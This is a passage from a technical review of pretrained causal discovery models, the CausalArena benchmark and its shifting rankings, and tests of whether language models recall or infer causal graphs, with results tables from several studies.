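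The paper also proves this difference for graphs whose links form no rings. If all weights have an absolute value above 1 and all noise terms have the same variance, ordinary standardized data reveal the directions of all but at most one of the links in each part of the graph that independencies leave undirected. With internal standardization and Gaussian noise, the data reveal none of these directions, even if the weight distribution is known.

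Four of AVICI's five developers worked on this paper and tested their own model. Like the algorithm that sorts by $R^2$, AVICI scored lower on internally standardized data than on ordinary simulated data. Ormaniec and colleagues suggest that AVICI may have been relying on the correlation pattern. PC and GES (another conventional search) did better on the new data, particularly in large systems, so the data were not harder for every method. But AVICI had trained only on tables from ordinary systems, and its unfamiliarity with the new data could alone have lowered its score. Retraining it on internally standardized systems would show how much of the loss remains.

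Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, argue that variance should carry no information about causal order because the scientist chooses how many ancestors to include in a graph. If a scientist leaves $X_1$ out of the chain, $X_2$ still has a variance of 5, but the model treats all of it as noise. They also object that internal standardization, as Ormaniec and colleagues used it, keeps each weight between 0.5 and 2 times the size of the noise.

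Their own generator picks a variable's weights as a random point inside a ball with one dimension per direct cause, assigns the remaining variance to noise, and rescales the total variance to 1. An effect can then be arbitrarily strong or weak compared with the noise. They tested only conventional algorithms. NOTEARS performed far better than most of them on ordinary simulated data, but its performance dropped the most on this generator and on four earlier alternatives.

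Herman and colleagues did not try to remove every pattern from their data. Causes still tend to have a slightly *higher* $R^2$ than effects, as they do in dense graphs with internal standardization. A common cause of many variables is easy to predict from them, because their separate noise terms average out, while an effect of many causes always keeps its own noise. Herman and colleagues expect real data to show the same tendency, but the few measurements available don't settle the matter. They cite two real time-series datasets, one of river flows and one from a laboratory device with known causal links, whose variance and $R^2$ patterns were at opposite extremes.

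### Eleven proteins in immune cells

Developers who want measured data with a known graph often use the 2005 dataset from Sachs and colleagues. It contains the levels of 11 proteins in individual human immune cells. Some of the cells were treated with reagents that activate or inhibit a protein. The accepted graph has 17 arrows.

Lorch and colleagues tested AVICI on 5,846 of these cells, including 4,091 from interventions on five proteins. They used the linear and nonlinear models because the gene model had been trained for a different kind of measurement. With the interventions labeled, the nonlinear model predicted 15 arrows and had an F1 of 0.27, so about four of the arrows were right. Its SHD was 16, compared with 17 for an empty graph. CSIvA scored far better on a protein network, but with simulated data.

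Labeling the interventions also helped much less than in simulation. On the shifted nonlinear data, interventions had raised AVICI's F1 from 0.62 to 0.71. On the proteins, the nonlinear model's F1 was 0.28 without the labels and slightly lower with them, using the same cells. The labels raised the linear model's F1 from 0.14 to 0.25. Most conventional methods also scored between 0.24 and 0.31, though GraN-DAG reached 0.47. The methods predicted between 7 and 46 arrows.

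Experts dispute the accepted graph, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to the models. Lorch and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Unmeasured proteins may be common causes of the measured ones, and signaling may contain feedback loops, which an acyclic graph cannot represent. The reagents probably don't set a protein's activity as cleanly as a simulated intervention does, and some may affect more than their listed targets. A model could therefore lose points for a correct arrow or gain them for a wrong one. The accepted graph has 17 arrows, so a few such scoring errors would change the ranking.

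The dataset is no better as a guide to which patterns real data contain. Reisach and colleagues calculated in 2023, from its 853 observational cells, that 82% of the directed paths in the accepted graph run from lower to higher $R^2$. Yet sorting by $R^2$ gave an average SHD of 14.4 on resampled data, compared with 16.2 for a random order and 11.4 for PC. The average varsortability was 0.65 in that paper and 0.57 in the 2021 paper. All of these sortability figures depend on the accepted graph being correct.

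### Wider simulators and better experiments

Developers have mostly responded by training on a broader range of systems. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) trained a model on simulated systems from many families. The model has about 139 million parameters, compared with AVICI's 4.2 million. It also receives statistics that researchers have long used to detect causal direction, so it does not have to learn them all during training. Separate parts of the network predict whether two variables are linked, which way the arrow points, and whether they share a hidden confounder. The model's average F1 on 14 real and partly simulated datasets was slightly higher than that of the methods it was compared with.

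Supplying statistics such as correlations may help a model on unfamiliar data, as Blöbaum and colleagues hope. But in ordinary simulated chains, correlations grow stronger along the causal order. The training systems therefore need to be free of that pattern, or the model can more easily use it as a shortcut.

A wider simulator also makes calibrated answers less certain. In the three-variable example, widening the range of weights cut the probability of the true chain from 100% to 27%. On a benchmark with the usual weights, this would look like a loss of accuracy, but the wider model would be safer for a scientist who doesn't know the weights.

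An experiment can distinguish causal graphs that the wider simulator leaves ambiguous. If a biologist silences $X_2$, only $X_3$ changes in the original chain, only $X_1$ changes in the reversed chain, and both change in the fork. This works for any nonzero weights, so intervening is a better remedy than guessing the weights again. AVICI's gene results are consistent with this, since its F1 rose from 0 to 0.34 with knockouts. However, those were perfect knockouts of every gene, and the protein data show that a network may gain much less from imprecise ones.

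### Looking for mismatch before trusting a graph

A scientist with access to the simulator can start by simulating, say, 1,000 tables of the same size as hers and comparing their share of zeros, correlations and $R^2$ values with those in her own data. If 90% of her readings are zeros and only one simulated table has that many, the network was trained on very little data like hers, and she should not rely on its output. This comparison could reveal the effect of a change in sequencing technology.

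Passing this test is much weaker evidence. The original chain with weights of 2 and the reversed chain with weights of 4.47 and 0.44 give identical standardized tables, so any comparison based on observational data would pass both, even though the narrow network gets every arrow wrong for one of them. Such a comparison can show that a table is unusual for the simulator, but not that the simulator connects tables to graphs the way nature does.

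The scientist can also check whether the predicted arrows mostly run from variables with low $R^2$ to variables with high $R^2$. If they do, the model may be relying on the shortcut. The pattern could also be real in her system, so it justifies looking for other evidence but not discarding the graph. Rerunning the analysis with the data in different units would expose a method that depends on variances, such as NOTEARS, but it wouldn't change the predictions of AVICI's linear and nonlinear models because their inputs are standardized first.

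Some developers train the model to produce its own warnings. Talupula and Sharma (2026), in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, describe a model for industrial time series called TCPFN. Along with each effect $\hat\tau$, it predicts the probability $p_0$ that the true effect is zero and the probability $p_{id}$ that the effect is identifiable. It then ranks possible arrows by

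$$\text{score} = |\hat\tau| \times (1-p_0) \times p_{id}.$$

TCPFN detected null effects with an F1 of 0.94. Its developers, at the company ProfitOps, call the signals "learned heuristics, not formal guarantees". That caution is justified because the signals come from training on simulated systems, so a mismatch with the real system can distort the warning as well as the estimate. On the Sachs proteins, which they treated as if they were a time series, a true arrow ranked above a false one only 63% of the time. No amount of training could let a signal distinguish worlds A and B in the Do-PFN example. They produce the same table, one with a real effect and the other with only a hidden confounder, so any signal computed from the table must be the same in both.

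Knockout data that the model has not seen provide a stronger test. Suppose a biologist sets aside all cells in which gene A was silenced, runs the model on the rest, and gets an arrow from A to B. If the arrow is right, B's activity should normally differ between the cells she set aside and untreated cells. Silencing a gene can affect many others, so she also needs to know how often random gene pairs show such a difference. If 30% do, then on average 6 out of 20 predicted arrows would pass by luck. She would need at least 10 to pass, which would happen by luck only about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the 20 tests are independent, which they are not if several arrows start at the same gene.

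This test cannot distinguish a direct effect from an indirect one. If A affects B only through C, silencing A still changes B, so the test accepts a false arrow from A to B. A model that generates data could help. *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (Mahajan, Gladrow and colleagues, 2024) presents a network that takes a table and a causal graph, infers the equations, and simulates interventions without further training. A biologist could give it two candidate graphs, one with the arrow from A to B and one without, and see which graph's simulated knockouts better match the measured ones. But the network assumes additive noise and no hidden confounders, so if neither graph fits, those assumptions could be wrong rather than the arrows.

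## CausalArena and the changing rankings of causal discovery models

Developers usually compare causal discovery models on simulated systems. That is a reasonable test for a conventional algorithm such as PC, which analyzes each dataset from scratch. A pretrained model also uses what it learned from its training systems. If the test systems resemble those, the model will score higher than a scientist studying a different kind of system should expect.

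Suppose model A has an average F1 of 0.8 on the kinds of system it was trained on and 0.4 on other kinds, while model B averages 0.55 on both. If 90% of a benchmark's systems are of kinds A was trained on, A scores 0.76 and ranks above B. If only 20% are, A scores 0.48 and ranks below B, even though neither model has changed.

This similarity is called pretraining-evaluation overlap. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a matter of degree, ranging from the same type of equation or the same simulator to the same system. It grows with time, because once a benchmark is public, its systems can end up in the next model's training data. Language models may even memorize the published answers. Keeping a benchmark secret forever would prevent this, but then nobody else could check whether its systems make sense. CausalArena, released in September 2026, is a compromise. Half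 of its simulated systems are public, and the developers are holding back the rest for a leaderboard and later releases.

### What the benchmark contains

CausalArena has 1,200 simulated systems in three families. A thousand are synthetic, with anonymous variables. They cover ten types of graph and five sizes, from 10 to 100 variables, and each system mixes several types of equation and noise. Three quarters of them include a deliberate difficulty, such as outliers or weak effects.

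Another hundred systems, the semantic family, imitate everyday operations. In one, wildfire smoke raises the reading of an official air monitor, a high reading can trigger an alert, and the alert changes how long people stay outdoors. The last hundred use scientific formulas. One of these computes air pressure at sea level from the pressure $p$ at a weather station, the station's height $z$, gravity $g$ and the air's virtual temperature $T_v$ (a temperature corrected for humidity), with $R_d$ as the gas constant of dry air:

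$$\text{sea-level pressure} = p\,\exp\left(\frac{g z}{R_d T_v}\right).$$

Language-model agents drafted these two hundred systems from human-written ideas, and the drafts went through several rounds of review. The methods under test receive only columns of numbers, so the stories are there to help people understand the errors.

The formulas in the formula systems hold exactly, which can mislead an algorithm that tests for independence. In the pressure system, for example, the altimeter setting is the sea-level pressure after rounding. Once the four inputs are fixed, sea-level pressure can't vary, so it seems to have no influence on the altimeter setting, and the algorithm may delete the true arrow between them. This may partly explain why PC's F1 was 0.33 on the semantic systems and 0.22 on the formula systems.

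Holding back half of the systems stops developers from training on those exact systems. It protects less against training on similar ones, because both halves of the synthetic family come from the same simulator, and the paper lists its settings in detail. New semantic systems should help more, because their authors can add them without changing the rest of the benchmark.

Li and colleagues tested seven pretrained models, ten conventional methods and a control. The control puts the variables in random order and regresses each on the ones before it. They also used 13 real tables with published graphs.

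### The ranking changes on real tables

The table shows average F1 for the pretrained models, two conventional methods and the control, using observational data only. Among the pretrained models, Arrow predicts which variables are linked and a causal order for them, CauScale is designed for large graphs, and SEA runs a conventional algorithm on many small sets of columns and combines the results. DAGMA is a conventional method that, like NOTEARS, finds a graph by gradient descent.

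| Method | Synthetic | Semantic | Formula | Real tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| GIES (conventional) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| CauScale | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| SEA | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Arrow | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| AVICI | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
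| DAGMA (conventional) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Random order (control) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

FoundCause ranks first on all three simulated families, but its F1 on the real tables is about the same as the control's. CDFM ranks first on the real tables but no higher than third on any simulated family. GIES, which has no pretraining, beats six of the seven pretrained models on the semantic systems.

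Thirteen tables are too few to settle whether CDFM or TabCausal is better. Scores vary a lot from table to table, with a standard deviation of 0.23 for FoundCause and 0.14 for CDFM. If we treat the tables as independent, CDFM leads FoundCause by about 2.4 standard errors but leads TabCausal by well under one. Three of the tables have only four variables and three true arrows. On one of these, about cardiac arrhythmia, TabCausal found all three arrows and added a false one, for an F1 of 0.86. On another, about ozone, it found none. Six of the 13 tables have fewer than ten variables. Without those six, TabCausal moves from second place to first, averaging about 0.37 to CDFM's 0.34 or so, by my calculation from the published scores.

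Much of FoundCause's collapse may come from the cutoff that turns its probabilities into a graph. On the real tables, FoundCause gave a randomly chosen true arrow a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one 76% of the time, compared with 78% for CDFM and 70% for TabCausal. But its graphs needed an average of 98.3 corrections, against 38.5 for CDFM's, so it drew far too many false arrows. CDFM's software computes a new cutoff for each table, whereas Li and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 0.5 for FoundCause. They chose it over FoundCause's own decision rule because it did better on the simulated systems. A biologist who only used the probabilities to rank candidate arrows would have noticed little difference between FoundCause and CDFM.

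FoundCause looks much better in its developers' own tests. Blöbaum and colleagues reported an average F1 of 0.531 on 14 datasets, ahead of 0.509 for a later version of TabCausal and 0.469 for CDFM. Eight of the datasets are simulations, though most of these use graphs from real applications. The developers ran FoundCause ten times on each dataset, with the columns reordered and some rows left out, and averaged the results, but did not do this for the other models. FoundCause does pick up some causal information from real measurements. On 102 real cause-effect pairs from the Tübingen collection, it got the direction right 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.6% for CDFM and 50% for Arrow.

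### TabCausal's lower score and the DAGMA comparison

In the paper that introduced TabCausal, Li and colleagues reported an average F1 of 0.811 on observational data from seven simulated families. A later version of the model scored 0.50 on CausalArena's synthetic family. On the 13 real tables, the earlier version scored 0.32 and the later one 0.34. The seven families probably overlapped with TabCausal's training data, since one of them imitates a pretraining simulator and the paper describes separate tests on families left out of training. The model may therefore have learned patterns specific to its own simulator and lost its advantage on other data.

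But methods with no pretraining also scored much lower on CausalArena.

| Method | Pretrained | F1 in the TabCausal paper | F1 on CausalArena's synthetic family | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabCausal | yes | 0.811 | 0.50 | 62% |
| SEA | yes | 0.647 | 0.40 | 62% |
| AVICI | yes | 0.551 | 0.32 | 58% |
| DAGMA | no | 0.717 | 0.28 | 39% |
| NOTEARS | no | 0.560 | 0.28 | 50% |
| PC | no | 0.496 | 0.31 | 63% |
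| GIES | no | 0.599 | 0.48 | 80% |

DAGMA's F1 fell from 0.717 to 0.28, the same as the random control's. DAGMA has no training data, so training-data overlap cannot explain its drop. The ten conventional methods kept 64% of their F1 on average, about as much as TabCausal did. Harder systems therefore explain much, and possibly nearly all, of TabCausal's drop.

The size of CausalArena's systems doesn't account for much of TabCausal's lower score. They have 10 to 100 variables, compared with 5 to 20 in the earlier systems, but TabCausal's F1 was only 0.56 even on those with 10. The deliberate difficulties don't account for much either, since its F1 was 0.54 on systems without them. The remaining possible explanations are the equations, the noise and the graphs themselves. Even a CausalArena system with 10 variables combines two to four types of equation, and one with 100 variables combines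 six to ten.

Difficulty also depends on the algorithm, so "harder" doesn't fully describe what happened to DAGMA. On an earlier set of semantic systems in the TabCausal paper, DAGMA's F1 fell to 0.276 while PC's rose to 0.649. An algorithm's built-in assumptions, like a model's training, can suit one simulator better than another, and DAGMA may have benefited from variance patterns like those that helped NOTEARS on ordinary simulated data. The comparison shows that a large drop is possible without pretraining overlap, but not how much overlap contributed to TabCausal's 0.811. Retraining TabCausal without one of the seven families, then testing it on that family, would measure this directly.

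### Systems outside the documented training

Li and colleagues tried to measure the effect of overlap within CausalArena. They checked each pretrained model's paper or code to see which of the benchmark's graph types, equations, noise distributions and distributions for variables without causes its training had covered. Average coverage across these four factors was lowest for CauScale and SEA, at 13%, and highest for FoundCause, at 49%, followed by TabCausal at 45%.

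They then compared each model with the average of four conventional methods (CDIS, GIES, IGSP and PC), separately for the categories its training had covered and for the others. If $F_m$ is the model's F1 and $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the average F1 of the four methods on the same categories, the model's relative lead is

$$R = \frac{F_m - F_{\text{ref}}}{F_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Dividing by $F_{\text{ref}}$ accounts for the fact that the unfamiliar categories may be harder for every method. TabCausal's lead was about 26% on familiar categories and 22% on unfamiliar ones. If the four methods average an F1 of 0.40, those leads correspond to F1 scores of about 0.50 and 0.49. FoundCause's lead was about 60% on both. AVICI's relative score fell the most, by 6 percentage points, and it was behind the conventional methods on both kinds of category. The order of the best models did not change.

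These losses are modest, but the check could easily miss larger ones. A system counts towards every type of equation it contains, so the same system can appear on both sides of the comparison. TabCausal's documentation covers 8 of the 16 types. If a small system uses three types at random, there is an 80% chance that it contains both familiar and unfamiliar ones, and for large systems this is almost certain. This overlap shrinks the measured loss. Graph types don't have this problem because each system has only one. In the comparison by graph type, AVICI's loss was 9 points.

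The check also depends on what developers chose to document, and it covers only the synthetic family, where familiar and unfamiliar categories share one simulator and any quirks it has. FoundCause's performance did not drop in this check, yet it only matched the random control on real tables, so passing the check is a poor guide to how a fixed cutoff will work outside the simulator.

FoundCause's lead may come more from its design than from the breadth of its training. When Blöbaum and colleagues retrained it on the same simulator without the 45 statistics it normally receives for each pair of variables, its average F1 on their 14 datasets fell from 0.531 to 0.169. They trained each reduced model only once, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

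### More rows and more variables

With 30 variables and observational data, most methods improved up to about 1,000 rows and then leveled off. FoundCause's F1 was 0.43 with 100 rows, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000. TabCausal's rose from 0.33 to 0.57 over the same range. More rows make estimates of correlations and distribution shapes more precise, but they don't train a frozen network to recognize unfamiliar patterns.

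Extra rows even hurt two of the models. Arrow's F1 fell from a peak of 0.36 to 0.33 at 10,000 rows, and CauScale's fell from 0.41 to 0.35. Arrow's training tables had at most 2,000 rows, so longer tables are outside the range it was trained on. Table length can't be the whole explanation, though, because FoundCause's training tables had fewer than 600 rows and its performance kept improving.

The number of variables matters more for the ranking. There are 90 possible arrows among 10 variables and 9,900 among 100. From the smallest systems to the largest, F1 fell for FoundCause (0.67 to 0.56), TabCausal (0.56 to 0.36), CDFM (0.54 to 0.27), Arrow (0.45 to 0.21) and AVICI (0.41 to 0.16). GIES barely changed (0.49 to 0.47). CauScale, whose training included graphs with hundreds of variables, improved (0.35 to 0.48).

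A biologist studying 10 genes would therefore do slightly better with CDFM than with GIES, but one studying 100 genes would do much better with GIES. The overall synthetic scores don't show this because the benchmark's designers weighted the five sizes equally, regardless of how many genes a laboratory measures.

### Interventions and the quality of the real graphs

The best evidence for TabCausal comes from data with interventions. On the seven families in its own paper, replacing 200 of the 1,000 observational rows with interventional ones raised its F1 from 0.811 to 0.952. GIES reached 0.780 and AVICI 0.844 with the same data.

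The same exchange helped much less on CausalArena. TabCausal's F1 stayed at 0.50 on the synthetic systems and rose from 0.42 to 0.45 on the semantic ones and from 0.47 to 0.53 on the formula ones. One likely reason is that the simulated experiments set few of the variables, on average about 4 of 23 in a semantic system and about 6 of 23 in a formula system. In a separate test with 30 variables, increasing the interventional rows from 200 to 800 raised TabCausal's F1 only from 0.539 to 0.542. A laboratory may therefore learn more by silencing more genes than by measuring more cells for each silenced gene.

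TabCausal clearly leads on the seven real tables that include interventions. Its F1 was 0.42 in its own paper, and the later version scored 0.46 on CausalArena, while GIES and AVICI scored between 0.28 and 0.29 both times. This comparison excludes CDFM and FoundCause because they can't use intervention labels. Without the interventional rows, the later version averaged about 0.37 on the same seven tables, so the interventions added roughly 0.09. Its score of 0.34 on observational data isn't comparable with the 0.46 because it is an average over all 13 tables.

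The seven tables provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Four contain measurements from PetShop, a single web application, and Blöbaum and colleagues found that two of them hold the same data with the columns in a different order. Two more come from laboratory devices whose designers know which parts affect which. The last is the Sachs protein data, whose graph is disputed. CausalArena's recall scores for the proteins come in steps of 0.05, which implies a graph with 20 arrows, whereas Blöbaum and colleagues used one with 17. Li and colleagues note that the graphs for all 13 tables come from experts or earlier experiments and that nobody has independently verified them as the only correct ones, so an F1 of 0.46 measures agreement with a published graph.

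The same four researchers at Nanjing University built both TabCausal and CausalArena. FoundCause beats TabCausal on all three of the benchmark's simulated families, and CDFM beats it on the full set of real tables, so the benchmark does not simply favor their own model. But they chose the real tables, the cutoffs and the version of each model, and the FoundCause result shows how much a cutoff can matter. Blöbaum and colleagues made similar choices in the tests that FoundCause won. An outside group could remove much of the doubt these choices create by running each model on new systems with the settings its developers recommend.

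## Language models that may recall causal answers instead of inferring them

Language models are subject to a kind of pretraining-evaluation overlap that numerical models avoid because they never see the variables' names. A language model's training data may include the paper that published the true graph, or thousands of statements that smoking causes lung cancer. The model can then give the right answer from memory, and how much a scientist can learn from that answer depends on the model's input.

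Some tests supply only the variables' names. A correct answer shows that the model knows something about the variables or can guess from what the names mean, but it can't show inference from data, because none are given. Other tests supply a list of correlations and independencies among variables called A, B and C. A model that answers many such questions correctly can work out what the list implies, but in real research someone would still have to establish the list with statistical tests.

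A model can also receive the data table itself. If the columns have their real headings, a correct answer about which of two variables causes the other could come from the headings or from the numbers. Swapping the two headings would help show which the model used. A model that uses the numbers should then reverse its answer, while a model that relies on the headings will keep it.

### The cause-effect pairs

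In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only the names of the variables in the Tübingen pairs, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which variable was the cause. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) recount in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* that the language models beat the best statistical methods on this and other public benchmarks. But the statistical methods received only the numbers, so they had to infer the causal direction from the shape of the distribution. A language model that has learned that higher places are colder can answer without the data.

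Kıcıman and colleagues also checked whether the models had seen the benchmark by giving them the first columns of the dataset, including the variable names, and asking for the rest. GPT-4 filled in 61% of the remaining cells correctly and completed 25% of the rows without error, according to *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023). For GPT-3.5, the figures were 58% and 19%. The benchmark was therefore very likely in the training data, though GPT-4 could have learned most of the answers from other text. Memorizing a benchmark inflates the score, and knowing the subject is a real ability that carries over to other questions, but neither involves the scientist's data.

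Feng and colleagues studied two small language models, OLMo and BLOOM, whose training text is public. Both tended to be more accurate about causal relations that their training text stated more often. OLMo's text contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and the reverse claim 99 times.

This correlation could be confounded, because people may write most often about the relations that are easiest to guess. Feng and colleagues therefore invented 100 causal relations between made-up words, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", and inserted each into training documents between 0 and 1,000 times. When they fine-tuned OLMo on these documents, its accuracy rose with the number of insertions (a correlation of 0.97). Because the researchers set the counts themselves, this is good evidence that repetition improves the answers.

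### Looking for memorized graphs

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues adapted the completion test to causal graphs in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025). GPT-4 listed every variable in Alarm, a patient-monitoring network, when given only the dataset's name. Nobody could deduce such a list from the name, so GPT-4 must have recalled it from memory.

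When the researchers supplied the variables but no arrows, GPT-4 drew every arrow correctly in three tiny textbook networks, Asia, Cancer and Earthquake, but its F1 on three larger networks was between 0.36 and 0.49. This version of the test is harder to interpret because a model can guess that smoking causes lung cancer without remembering Asia, a network about lung disease. A later test in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a model can recall Asia. Given only the network's name, gpt-5-nano wrote out almost the whole graph, leaving out one artificial variable. It showed little or no recall of four other networks.

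Another approach is to test models on graphs published after their training data end. Srivastava and colleagues collected four such graphs, one on Alzheimer's disease, two on COVID-19 and one on bus delays in Sweden. Given only a dataset's name, GPT-4 could not name any of the variables. Surprisingly, it also scored zero on the arrows when given the full list of variables. In a separate experiment, a language model that explored the same Alzheimer's graph step by step from the variables' names reached an F1 of 0.56. The zeros may therefore reflect the prompt or the answer format, so they are weak evidence about memory.

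The 0.56 on the Alzheimer's graph is more informative, because the same step-by-step method scored 0.93 on Asia. Memorization probably explains part of the gap, but the Alzheimer's graph is also less certain. Five experts each drew a version and disagreed substantially, and the final graph includes every arrow that at least two drew. Its late publication date rules out only word-for-word recall, because many of its arrows, such as those from age to brain measurements, may have been common knowledge for decades.

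In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o each dataset's name and the title of its paper, then asked it to name the variables. GPT-4o named all 11 proteins in the Sachs data, but matched between 0 and 4 names on each of five other benchmarks. Batool and colleagues therefore left Sachs out of their main results.

Low recall of names can't rule out earlier exposure, as the researchers acknowledge. The test requires exact matches and doesn't cover arrows, so a model could know a graph's causal relations and still fail. One of the benchmarks with no matches, a five-variable network about coma, comes from a 1984 dissertation, and other texts could have repeated its contents in the four decades since.

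KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, found no sign of memorization in GPT-5.2. In their system, GPT-5.2 drafts a graph from descriptions of the variables, statistical tests flag possible errors, and GPT-5.2 revises the draft. Their company, Causify AI, is building a product that includes this system. They asked GPT-5.2 to complete a distinctive sentence from each benchmark's paper, and it made up plausible but wrong endings. It also could not identify the papers from the variables' descriptions.

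KaPatel and colleagues then deleted every description from the prompts for a simulated chemical plant, leaving only labels such as X1 and X2, which the published graph also uses. F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07. They take this as strong evidence against memorization, but such labels alone could hardly identify which published graph to recall.

Their test on weather-station data is more convincing. They replaced the names, reworded the descriptions and left out the dataset's name, and F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79, so GPT-5.2 was probably not recalling the benchmark's answers. But the new descriptions still explained what each instrument measured, so the model could still use what it had read about sunlight and humidity. KaPatel and colleagues call this semantic reasoning, and it may be reasoning, but its premises come from the training text, not the table.

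### When the names carry no information

Replacing names with letters also removes that knowledge. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* describes a test built from short stories about causal processes, on which GPT-4 scored only 5.34 points lower when the stories were nonsensical than when they agreed with common sense. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) compared random letters with names from the Tübingen pairs, in questions about what an intervention changes. Some of the interventions cut a well-known causal link, which a model that merely repeats facts should answer incorrectly. GPT models did about equally well overall with letters and with names, so they were not relying purely on memory. However, the questions in tests like these describe the causal relations, so they measure whether a model can use a causal graph,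 which is easier than finding one.

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) built Corr2Cause, a benchmark for the harder task of inferring causal answers. Each question lists the correlations and independencies among two to six variables, rules out hidden variables, and proposes a causal claim. The claim counts as true only if it holds in every graph in the Markov equivalence class. For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C, and the claim is "A directly causes C". The claim is true if A and B are independent of each other, because C must then be a collider. It counts as false if A and B are independent only given C, because the arrow between A and C could then point either way.

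Jin and colleagues tested 17 language models on 1,162 questions, only 180 of which have the answer "yes". A model that always answers "no" would be right 85% of the time, so they report F1 for the "yes" answers, which is 0 for such a model. None of the 17 models did much better than chance. Fine-tuning on 200,000 similar questions raised scores a great deal, but the models lost much of that gain when the researchers changed the variables' letters or reworded the claims. The F1 of a fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 0.86 to 0.47 when only the letters changed, so models can evidently memorize patterns even when the vari

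names mean nothing.

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, do much better without fine-tuning. The table combines results from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) and *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026). Random guessing scores 0.20.

| Model | F1 with one prompt | F1 when the model builds the graph first |
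|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.89 |

All the models except GPT-4 also received instructions for the PC algorithm, so the improvement isn't due only to better models. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and larger ones may score higher.

One test question shows what the models have to do. There are five variables, and the claim is that A and C have a common effect. The list of independencies leaves six links: A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D. The rest is deduction:

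1. A and B are independent, and both are linked to C, so C is a collider: A → C ← B.
2. B and D are independent given A and C. If D caused C, holding C fixed would make B and D dependent, so the arrow must be C → D.
3. D → A would create a loop through C, so the arrow must be A → D.

D is therefore a common effect of A and C in every possible graph, and the claim is true. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, wrongly deleted the link between A and D, and answered "no". When Sun and colleagues made it fill in a fixed form with the links and arrows before answering, it answered "yes". The form matters more than the extra step, since a two-step version in ordinary prose scored 0.68, below the 0.73 that the same model scored with one prompt in that run.

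Two further tests suggest that Qwen3.5-27B infers its answers rather than recalling them. Using new letters lowered its F1 only from 0.86 to 0.83. Sun and colleagues also hid the list of independencies and replaced the model's graph with one that reversed the correct answer, and the model switched its answer 90% of the time. The model makes most of its remaining errors when building the graph rather than reading it.

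Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that language models can't overcome such errors through training or prompting. They prove that if two candidate answers have nearly identical internal representations, with similarity $1-\delta$, the gap between their scores is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\delta}$. The proof assumes that training barely changes how the model represents its inputs. They propose asking a language model what each intervention would change, then using an outside program to update the probabilities of the candidate graphs from its answers. On Corr2Cause, this method matched the 0.92 scored by a fine-tuned model.

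Roy and Parbhoo's own example undermines their argument. They say that a chain and a fork produce identical lists of independencies but "require opposite labels". In Corr2Cause, the label depends only on the list and the claim, so it has to be the same for both graphs. If the two graphs imply different results for an intervention, a language model can't tell from the list which result is correct. It would need outside knowledge, and variables called A and B provide none. Roy and Parbhoo also tested their method on graphs with up to 24 variables, but every correct answer there is "no", so a model that always said "no" would get a perfect score.

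High scores on Corr2Cause show that recent models can carry out a causal deduction with few mistakes. This has limited practical value, because the PC algorithm makes the same deduction without error when the listed independencies are correct. In a laboratory, the hard part is getting a correct list of independencies from 100 noisy rows of data.

Language models may also be poor at extracting a causal answer from a pasted table. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, point out that a language model reads numbers as text, whereas a conventional algorithm does arithmetic on them. They report that supplying data did not reliably improve the models' answers. Their experiments predate the current models, and an AI agent can now avoid the problem by running statistical code.

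### Mixing memory with data

A language model that only recalls what it has read may still help a scientist who has a small dataset and many possible graphs. Batool and colleagues' method builds one graph from the data with GES and another from GPT-4o's judgments about described variables, keeps the arrows on which the two graphs agree, and scores the rest. The table gives average F1.

| Dataset | GES, data only | GPT-4o, descriptions only | Combined |
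|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Coma | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Milk filtration | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Gait | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

Combining GPT-4o's judgments with GES worked much better than using either alone on four datasets. On the gait data, where GPT-4o had little relevant background knowledge, adding its judgments made the graph worse than the one GES produced alone.

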